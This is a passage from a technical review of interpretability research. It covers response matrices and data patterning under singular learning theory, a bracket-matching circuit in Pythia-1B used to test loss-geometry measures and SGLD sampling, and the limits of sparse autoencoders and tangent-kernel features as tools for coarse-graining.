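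Random sets are a weak baseline because many clusters consist of a single repeated token, and any method that gives similar values to identical tokens would keep such a cluster together. A stricter control would use random groups of the same token, taken from different contexts. Searching for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358, fewer than in the smallest model. The researchers suggest that as models grow, sampling gets harder and distances get noisier, and that larger models may respond to more patterns at once.

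Cost is another obstacle, because each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues spent about \$2,000 to measure all 384 attention heads in Pythia 410M at one point in training, and about \$5,000 to measure the same number of heads in Pythia 1.4B.

### Groups without a flow

A susceptibility measures how a network component responds to a change in the data. Computing one doesn't sum over any of the network's variables, rescale those that remain or produce a smaller network. There is therefore no coarse-graining step that could be repeated to produce a renormalization flow.

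The Ising chain shows the difference between measuring a response and renormalizing. At $K=1$ its susceptibility is 7.39. After one decimation the coupling is 0.66, and the surviving spins have a susceptibility of 3.76 to a field applied only to them. Each susceptibility is a measurement at one scale, and renormalization is the rule that connects them. No such rule yet connects the response matrix of a neural network with that of a coarser version of the same network.

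The matrix can still suggest what the variables at a middle level should be. Heads that respond alike are candidates for one group, and so are tokens that provoke the same responses. Gordon and colleagues explain the groups of tokens by splitting the data into *modes*, which are patterns in what tends to follow what. In simplified notation, the vector of responses to token $y$ in context $x$ is

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha(xy)\,\chi_\alpha - \bar\chi$$

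Here $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly mode $\alpha$ accounts for this token and depends only on the data, $\chi_\alpha$ is the network's response to that mode, and $\bar\chi$ is an average. If two tokens differ only in a mode to which the network doesn't respond, their response vectors are the same, so the measurement puts them in the same group. The grouping therefore leaves out the differences to which the network is insensitive, much as convolutional networks trained on the random hierarchy model were insensitive to the choice among synonyms.

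For real text, nobody knows the full conditional probabilities that define the modes, so this explanation of the clusters remains a hypothesis. Baker and colleagues hope that factorizing the response matrix will recover combinations of the modes, "or at least a coarse-graining of them". The result would describe patterns in the data, and an analyst would still have to turn it into a description of the network.

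Choosing a cutoff would also be difficult, because keeping only the directions with the most variance can discard a circuit. In layer 1 of the small transformer, keeping 99% of the variance would retain only the uniform direction and lose the induction circuit, which accounts for 0.39%. The cluster search has a similar gap because it rejects the dense middle of the data, where tokens don't separate cleanly. Neither method bounds the effect of what it leaves out.

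An analyst also can't use the groups to predict how they will behave, because three response directions aren't enough to run the network or to work out the next layer's responses from those of the layer before. Ji and colleagues used a bracket-matching circuit to test a separate question, whether the geometry of the loss identifies the same components as interventions do.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

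A group of heads is more convincing if it can guide an intervention. Wang and Murfet use the response matrix in reverse, which they call *patterning*. If $dh$ is a small change in how much weight each training example gets, the observables change by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, apart from a constant factor. To obtain a desired change, they calculate

$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks out the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect to first order.

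Their first target was the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter transformer. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most closely tied to it by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each setting. When they removed the tokens from the loss, almost no induction heads formed. Quadrupling the tokens' weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead of one or two. This confirms that the second direction identifies the right tokens. But those tokens are largely repeated phrases, and anyone who knew what the circuit does would expect it not to form without them.

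The second experiment, a harder test, trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore score perfectly on this data either by checking the nesting or by counting. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

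Singular learning theory provides a way to influence which solution a network learns. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller learning coefficient is more probable under Bayesian learning, by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, and added more of them. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

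| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Make the nesting rule less likely | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Make the counting rule less likely | 0.497 |

Both changes had the intended effect, although every added string gets the same answer under either rule. The measurements supported the explanation only for the "almost nested" strings, which raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solutions as predicted. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting solutions, but they lowered the coefficient for all the networks, and most for those that had learned nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. The argument also assumes that ordinary training favours the same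 solutions as Bayesian learning, an assumption they describe as a hypothesis.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a much larger network, a *reward model* built on Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores responses to help train a language model, and many reward models give higher scores to long, heavily formatted text. They measured how each of 74,508 training examples affected the loss on three parts of a benchmark. In the easy part the better answer has the richer style, in the normal part the styles match, and in the hard part the worse answer has the richer style.

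Retraining with the calculated weights raised accuracy on the hard part from 42.4% to 56.6%, lowered it on the easy part from 87.6% to 73.6%, and hardly changed it overall. A reweighting based on length alone did far worse. The same weights raised hard-part accuracy by 16.0 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design.

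This result is useful in practice but is weaker evidence for the theory. The observables were benchmark losses, so the experiment provides no evidence about groups of components. The same benchmark was used to define the target and measure the improvement. The requested changes were also about as large as the losses, so Wang and colleagues used the theory as a guide to direction and chose the strength by trial and error. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on current data-centre GPUs.

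The choice of observables strongly affected the results. Accuracy on the easy part of the harmless requests, which a model should answer, fell by 44.1 points, though the overall score did not show this. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training examples in which a long answer is preferred to a short refusal. Restoring those examples to their normal weight reduced the drop to 13.3 points. When they instead split the three observables into fifteen, separating subjects such as code, mathematics and safety, the drop was only 1.7 points. However, the gain on the hard part shrank to 10.2 points, and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

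## Whether loss geometry agrees with circuits

A coarse description of a network should agree with a circuit wherever researchers already know the circuit. If the description misses components that interventions show to be essential, there is little reason to trust it on behaviour that nobody has explained. Baker and colleagues made a check of this kind when they identified induction heads, but their transformer was very small.

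Larger pretrained models rarely allow such a check, because few of them have a circuit found by other means. The overlap that Gordon and colleagues found with sparse autoencoder features doesn't substitute for one, because it doesn't establish how a model uses those features. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues worked out a circuit in Pythia-1B and used it to test the local learning coefficient and the Fisher information, two measures of the *geometry* of the loss, meaning how the loss rises as weights move away from their trained values. They asked whether the components that the data constrain most tightly also matter most when removed, and whether the two quantities change at the same points in training.

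### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The task is to match brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )", with up to four kinds of bracket and 16 levels of nesting. When the next bracket is a closing one, the model should choose the kind that matches the most recent unclosed bracket. A simple algorithm does this with a *stack*, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its latest entry at each closing one. Researchers can work out the correct stack at every position, so they can look for that stack inside the network.

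Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. Its top prediction is right at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its wrong predictions are opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using any geometry. They removed components one at a time, restored them to a damaged network until most of its ability returned, and traced what each one passes on. This gave 26 of the 144 components a role in one of five stages:

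1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read off the type of bracket required.
4. One MLP converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The evidence is strongest for the second stage. The researchers fitted 24 directions that encode the stack and deleted them from the outputs of the eight components. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas deleting 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. A linear formula could recover the nesting depth quite well even from the untrained network, so only reading information from the activations would have been a poor test.

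The circuit is still only an approximate reference. When the researchers kept only the directions they had named in 24 components, the network retained 76% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. Some roles also shifted during training. On a version of the task with two kinds of bracket, one head in layer 7 helped early on, but by the end of training, removing it slightly improved performance.

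### One map from weights to predictions

Suppose we shift one component's weights by $u$, measuring each shift relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. Let $K(u)$ be the average KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the shifted model's. In singular learning theory, we study how quickly $K$ rises as the shift grows. A circuit analyst instead replaces the component's output, for example with zero, and measures how the predictions change.

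Shifting a component's weights changes its output by some amount at every position. If an analyst leaves the weights alone and adds the same amounts to the output, every later layer receives the same input as in the shifted model, so the predictions are identical. Every change to a component's weights is therefore equivalent to an intervention on its activations. The converse is not true, because an analyst can insert outputs that no single setting of the weights would produce. Zeroing a component corresponds to a change of weights, but a very large one.

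Ji and colleagues used this equivalence to see which variables a random shift disturbs. For a head in layer 14 that reads the required bracket type, they kept only the part of the output change along three directions encoding the answer. That part produced 67% of the full change's effect on the predictions, compared with 3–4% for random sets of 94 directions. In the fourth stage's MLP, however, the answer directions produced about 9% of the effect, hardly more than random sets of 166 directions. Each figure comes from only eight sampled shifts.

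If each weight moves at random by a typical amount $r$, the average divergence is

$$\langle K\rangle = A\,r^2 + B\,r^4 + \dots, \qquad A = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

Here $F$ is the component's Fisher matrix, and its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues $\mu_i$. Odd powers of $r$ cancel because a shift and its opposite are equally likely. The *quartic coefficient* $B$ is the first correction beyond curvature. When two components shift together, $K$ also contains *mixed terms*, which measure how much changing one component alters the effect of changing the other.

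When $K$ is purely quadratic, the usual estimate of the learning coefficient becomes

$$q = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + 1/(\tau r^2)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly a rise in loss reduces a setting's probability. The formula has the same form as the one for learning kernel eigenmodes, with a soft cutoff at $1/(\tau r^2)$. If $\tau$ is small, $q$ is proportional to the Fisher trace. If $\tau$ is large, each direction steeper than the cutoff adds about one half, so $q$ counts the constrained directions.

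A one-weight example shows why the trace and the count can disagree. Let the output be Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $s\theta$, and suppose training gives $\theta = 1$. Then $K = \tfrac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2$. Setting $\theta$ to zero raises $K$ by $s^2/2$, and $A$ is also $s^2/2$. If $s$ grows from 0.1 to 10, both rise from 0.005 to 50, but the learning coefficient stays at one half. A component can therefore become much more important while the number of its directions that the data constrain stays the same.

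### Curvature inside the safe region

To keep the measurement local, Ji and colleagues accepted only shifts that changed the average predictions by at most 0.02 nats of divergence, the loss by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy by at most two percentage points. They measured all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints saved during training.

Inside this region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, so the learning coefficient, which is meant to capture more than curvature, measured little else. In the main test at large $\tau$, the quartic part typically contributed about 0.03% of the learning coefficient estimate. At the final checkpoint, a directly sampled estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

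The Fisher eigenvalues also have no gap, so the count kept rising with $\tau r^2$, about fourfold for each tenfold increase over much of the range. An analyst who wanted to keep only the constrained directions would have to choose the cutoff on other grounds.

### Which measures followed the circuit

At the final checkpoint, ranking components by their estimated learning coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64 over all components. To compare measures across training, Ji and colleagues correlated their changes between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in the effect of removing it was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

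Most of this agreement isn't specific to individual components, since the correlation was 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's removal effect with the median effect over the whole model. The table also includes the count at a large $\tau$ and the *gain Fisher*, which measures the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output. For these two, the correlations also exclude what the Fisher trace explains.

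| Measure | Own removal effect | Model-wide median effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace changes with the whole model partly because it depends on weights outside the component. By mixing weights from different checkpoints, the researchers attributed 44% of the trace's changes to later layers, 35% to earlier layers, and only 21% to the component itself.

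The count is specific to each component, but it fails among the components of the circuit, where an interpreter most needs it. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow in importance along directions that the data already constrain, as in the one-weight example. The gain Fisher does much better, but it is nearly an ablation itself, because turning a component's output down by 5% has an effect almost proportional to it. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that weak and full removal agree. This makes the gain Fisher convenient for scoring components, but weak evidence that geometry can find a circuit independently.

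### Components that matter together

Measuring one component at a time can also miss a group whose members compensate for one another's removal. For example, if a network computes $a + b - ab$ with $a = b = 1$, setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0.

For part of training, removing all eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer together had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. At step 32,000, removing them together reduced the preference for the right bracket by 2.80 units of log-odds, while the reductions from removing them one at a time added up to 0.08. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate removal effects (0.71), but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

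For pairs of components, Ji and colleagues measured *interaction curvature*, the part of the joint response that neither component's own response can reproduce. They compared it with the effect of removing both components, beyond their separate effects and what a linear model of the pair predicts. Across 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs.

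This result is repeatable but weak, and 28 of the 43 pairs come from the same eight heads. It is also far from providing a method for finding groups. The 144 components form 10,296 pairs, and the researchers used a circuit they already had to choose which ones to test.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

Most published learning coefficients for language models come from SGLD, a noisy form of gradient descent that Baker and colleagues also use. Ji and colleagues ran it on the full Pythia-1B model and five of its parts at four checkpoints, using both the standard software library's settings and the weaker ones from their own earlier sweep. The table gives the size of the shift relative to the typical weight. Its last column gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint, where the loss before sampling is 1.38 nats.

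| Settings | Typical shift in weights | Runs that ended in the safe region | Loss during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Library, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Earlier sweep | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The noise causes most of this movement. Over 160 steps of size 0.00001, it moves each weight by about 0.04, which is several times the size of a typical weight. With the library's smaller step size, the walk instead trained the model further, in effect, on the test strings. The loss fell below its starting value, and the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true learning coefficient cannot be negative.

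Pulling the weights back more strongly doesn't solve the problem. Keeping shifts to 5% of a typical weight would require a localization strength $\gamma$ of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the library settings. At that strength the pull overwhelms the loss, so the samples carry almost no information about the network.

The wide-ranging estimates from the earlier sweep tracked the development of one variable, the distance to the latest unclosed bracket, better than any local measure did, though only for overall levels and not for changes between checkpoints. But the full model's estimate also had a correlation of about 0.99 with the fall in its ordinary loss. If the noise damages every checkpoint to a similar degree, the measured rise in loss is largest for the checkpoint that started with the lowest loss, so an analyst could mistake ordinary improvement for a change in geometry. This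 explanation fits early training much better than the period after step 2,000.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to all earlier estimates. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, and Ji and colleagues didn't rerun that version. They compared the learning coefficient with how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded before its loss rises by 0.5 nats. The two were nearly linearly related over a long stretch of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

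That is a useful independent check, but it concerns large disturbances, since 0.5 nats is five times the limit for the safe region. The fit is also across checkpoints from training, so a shared trend can produce much of the agreement. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where the learning coefficient can be calculated exactly. The adaptive sampler did best, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. They also noted that existing convergence theorems rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. Their benchmark supports the adaptive sampler where the answer is known, but doesn't establish how far that sampler moves a language model's weights. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic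 Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends that researchers state the radius they use and check whether their conclusions hold at other radii.

Several developers of the SGLD-based methods, including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, have since moved to a new organization, Resolution. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have replied publicly to the criticism.

### Other text, other units and susceptibilities

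Geometry and removal effects agreed less closely outside the artificial strings. At the final checkpoint, their correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among attention heads alone. Deleting the stack directions still lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%. The natural sample contained only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a separate circuit for it.

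The choice of units also had a large effect. When the researchers shifted every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. That change also altered the overall size of the shifts. No principle yet determines which units are right, so an analyst could try several and pick the ones that best match a known circuit.

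These results cover only one model and one task, and they test curvature and learning coefficients rather than susceptibilities. A susceptibility also depends on the choice of probe data, so it could separate two components with the same Fisher trace. It could also be affected by the same sampler problem. With the settings that Baker and colleagues used, localization alone lets each weight move by about 0.06, and whether that is local depends on the size of the weights in their small transformer.

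The bracket circuit would be a good test of susceptibilities. The eight components that update the stack should respond similarly to changes in nested text, and differently from the five heads that read the stack. Measuring all 144 components would cost roughly \$2,000 per checkpoint at the price per head that Baker and colleagues paid for Pythia 1.4B.

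## Sparse autoencoders and other tools with adjustable resolution

Attention heads and MLPs are fixed parts of a network, and a single head can have several functions. Many interpretability researchers therefore look for features in the activations instead, using sparse autoencoders, which let them choose how many features to extract. That choice looks like a choice of resolution, so Greenspan and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders as a possible form of explicit renormalization.

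### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Single neurons make poor features because they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly.

Spaces with many dimensions have room for this. The overlap between two directions is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, its typical size is about 0.016. If 40 features with random directions are active at equal strength, their combined interference with another feature is about a tenth of that feature's own signal. If 4,000 are active, the interference is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are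 active at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* uses this sparsity to look for the directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a *latent*, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Together the directions form the *dictionary*. Training minimizes

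$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where $S$ penalizes active latents and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$ (TopK), or $k$ per input on average (BatchTopK). A researcher then reads the texts on which a latent is active and tries to say what it detects.

### Dictionary size as a scale

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. This is called *feature splitting*. In Greenspan and colleagues' example, a "scientist" latent becomes separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They compare this to a physical system in which quantities that look identical at low resolution become distinct at higher resolution. On this reading, using a smaller dictionary is a form of coarse-graining, and the dictionary's size is the cutoff.

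Greenspan and colleagues don't accept dictionary size alone as the scale. They class it as a control parameter, like width and learning rate. That seems right, because no rule like decimation produces a small dictionary from a large one, so an analyst who wants a smaller dictionary has to train another autoencoder.

Sparse autoencoders also lack a rescaling step to put dictionaries of different sizes in common units, and a suitable measure of relevance. The training loss favours latents that reduce the squared error in the activations, but a small part of an activation can have a large effect on what the network does.

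Increasing the dictionary's size doesn't reveal a clear point at which it is complete either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each doubling of the number of latents reduced the reconstruction error, but the reduction shrank gradually, from 18% for the first doubling to 6% for the last.

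### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that the broad latent often loses its meaning after splitting, which is the main harm splitting does. They began with artificial data built from four features, one present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them.

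The researchers then let one of the rare features occur only alongside the common one, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The common feature's latent stayed inactive whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the average number of active latents for the pair falls from 0.30 to 0.25 per input, so this arrangement has a lower sparsity penalty. The researchers call this *feature absorption*.

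They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. One latent appeared to detect tokens starting with S, but it didn't respond to "short". A latent for that word responded instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the direction for an initial S as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Deleting it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

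Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses many cases, since it counts only those in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

Absorption is a serious problem for using dictionary size as a scale. The coarse variable "starts with S" gradually becomes "starts with S, except for certain words", and an analyst would need to find every absorbing latent to restore it. A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps in cases nobody thought to check.

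### One network, many dictionaries

The fourth test for a middle level is whether a description remains stable when researchers retrain the network. Autoencoders can fail an easier version of this test, in which the network stays the same and only the autoencoder's random starting weights change.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired them across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. The researchers counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. In a larger autoencoder for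 Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had a clear meaning, so a single training run misses features that an interpreter might want.

The overlap was greater for autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total activity of the latents than for TopK autoencoders. It also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. A finer-resolution description therefore depends more on chance differences in how the autoencoder was trained.

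Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that don't break into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information entirely.

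The other latents mostly overlapped with existing ones, and adding them made reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed their counterparts. By adding new latents and swapping overlapping ones, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. This procedure is the closest thing to a rule connecting dictionary sizes, but it only works between already trained dictionaries, and it relies on a similarity threshold the researchers chose by inspection.

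Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. The latent for Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent out of five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

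This result undermines the idea that a "scientist" latent simply splits into latents for individual scientists. Einstein is also German and a celebrity, and his name begins with E, so the latent for Einstein has several coarse parents. Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two for each object. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for each object. The larger dictionary replaces the basic features with combinations of them rather than revealing finer detail.

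Evaluations in 2026 continued to question sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether they beat random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy and latents with multiple meanings. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the way an autoencoder functions doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

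### Autoencoders built for several levels

*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of $m$ at once:

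$$\sum_{m}\Big\|x - \hat x_{\text{first } m}\Big\|^2$$

In their main experiment, $m$ took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The four-feature example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for the common feature but not the one for the rare feature. If the common latent doesn't activate when both features are present, the small dictionary reconstructs neither, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. This extra error can outweigh the gain in sparsity. The argument doesn't apply when a broad latent and a narrower one join at the same value of $m$, because every dictionary that contains the broad latent then also contains the narrower one.

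Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on an artificial tree of 20 features, a small model trained on children's stories, and Gemma-2-2B. In the story model, an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for female words that included "Lily" and a separate one for "Lily". On Gemma-2-2B, they compared the method with six other types of autoencoder. The table shows the results for the type most similar to theirs, with an average of 40 active latents per token.

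| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect each first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka version was also better at isolating single concepts, though training took about 50% longer.

This improves coarse-graining because the coarse dictionary is now part of the fine one, so an analyst can lower the resolution by dropping the later latents. However, the remaining latents don't change to make up for the missing ones, unlike the coupling $K$ in the Ising chain. The researchers also choose the dictionary sizes in advance and still measure relevance by reconstruction error. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run.

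Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the autoencoder chooses its active latents. An ordinary one computes them all at once. Theirs uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the dictionary direction $d$ that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d\cdot r_t)\,d, \qquad r_0 = x$$

Here $d$ has length one. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so the next latent has to capture something new. This suits hierarchies in which a narrow feature's direction is perpendicular to its parent's, an arrangement that earlier work had found in language models.

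The researchers built an artificial tree with 11 broad concepts, three of which had three narrower concepts each, and compared their method, matching pursuit, with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed broad concepts into narrow ones. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but made concepts with the same parent look more opposed than they were. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between and within levels when concepts on the same level were weakly or moderately similar, but did worse on both when those concepts were very similar.

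In four pretrained vision models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than the other autoencoders with the same number of active latents. It also lets an analyst adjust the resolution after training, because an additional step never increases the error. A TopK autoencoder, by contrast, can get worse when it uses more latents than it used in training.

The steps don't necessarily go from coarse to fine, though. Matching pursuit takes the strongest match first, so it will pick "dog" before "animal" if an activation contains more of "dog". Most of the evidence from real networks comes from image models, and the results on language are only preliminary. Costa and colleagues say they meant the method as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a better autoencoder.

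A third approach would represent the hierarchy explicitly. Greenspan and colleagues mention work by Andrew Mack and others on probabilistic autoencoders that arrange features in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. In such a graph, "Einstein" could have both "scientist" and "German" as parents, which a tree would not allow. Greenspan and colleagues listed the paper as under review in February 2026 and gave no results from it.

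### Features from the tangent kernel

The empirical tangent kernel, which PIRAMID used in its experiments, provides features without a trained dictionary. An analyst computes the kernel on a set of inputs and sets the resolution by choosing how many of the leading eigenmodes to keep. Each eigenmode assigns a number to every input, so it can act as a feature detector. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin (2025) compared these eigenmodes with features that were already known or that other software could label.

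In a network that adds numbers modulo 29, the eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, after the first 56 modes and after the next 56. The first block almost exactly matched the waves in the two separate input numbers, and the second matched the waves in their sum and difference. The first block was there before training because it follows from the network's design and input encoding, so a sharp drop that looks like a natural cutoff is not enough to show that the network has learned something. The second block's match with the sum waves developed during training and grew fastest near the start of grokking.

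Lin ran 1,024 short passages from children's stories through Gemma-3-270M, took 25 modes from each of the 18 layers, and compared them with principal component analysis of the activations. For each of 14 grammatical features, Lin chose the best mode on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it.

The kernel scored higher on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns it scored 0.994 against 0.964, and for singular words 0.806 against 0.732. Lin didn't compare it with a sparse autoencoder, because the passages contained only about 65,000 tokens, probably too few to train one. The results are also correlational. PIRAMID's deletion test adds causal evidence for modular addition, but not for the language model.

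Eigenmodes avoid some of the problems of dictionaries. Keeping 50 modes instead of 25 leaves the first 25 unchanged, so nothing splits, and the exact answer for a given network and set of inputs doesn't depend on a random seed. But when several eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual modes are close to arbitrary and only the space they span has a clear meaning, which is why Lin compared whole blocks in the addition network. A kernel's modes must also be orthogonal as patterns over the inputs. A broad feature and a narrower one within it, such as "animal" and "dog", are present on some of the same inputs, so they can't both be modes.

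## Bounding the effect of discarded detail

An analyst who describes a network with 50 eigenmodes, or a small dictionary of latents, can measure how much of the network's activity the description leaves out. For safety, it matters more how much the omitted activity can change the network's behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee of separation of scales, which would keep any resulting change in a chosen observable within the error budget $\varepsilon$.

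### How coarse variables screen off fine ones

The guarantee rests on a property that Greenspan and colleagues call hierarchical conditional independence. Coarse variables $z$ *screen off* the fine variables $u$ if anyone who knows $z$ learns nothing more about the observable $X$ from $u$:

$$p(X\,|\,z,u) = p(X\,|\,z)$$

In the Ising chain, once we know the two remaining spins beside a removed spin, the removed spin gives no further information about more distant spins. Even if we don't know those two, its correlation with other spins decays with distance, falling to 0.004 after twenty sites at $K=1$. Short-range interactions therefore let physicists bound the effect of fine detail far away.

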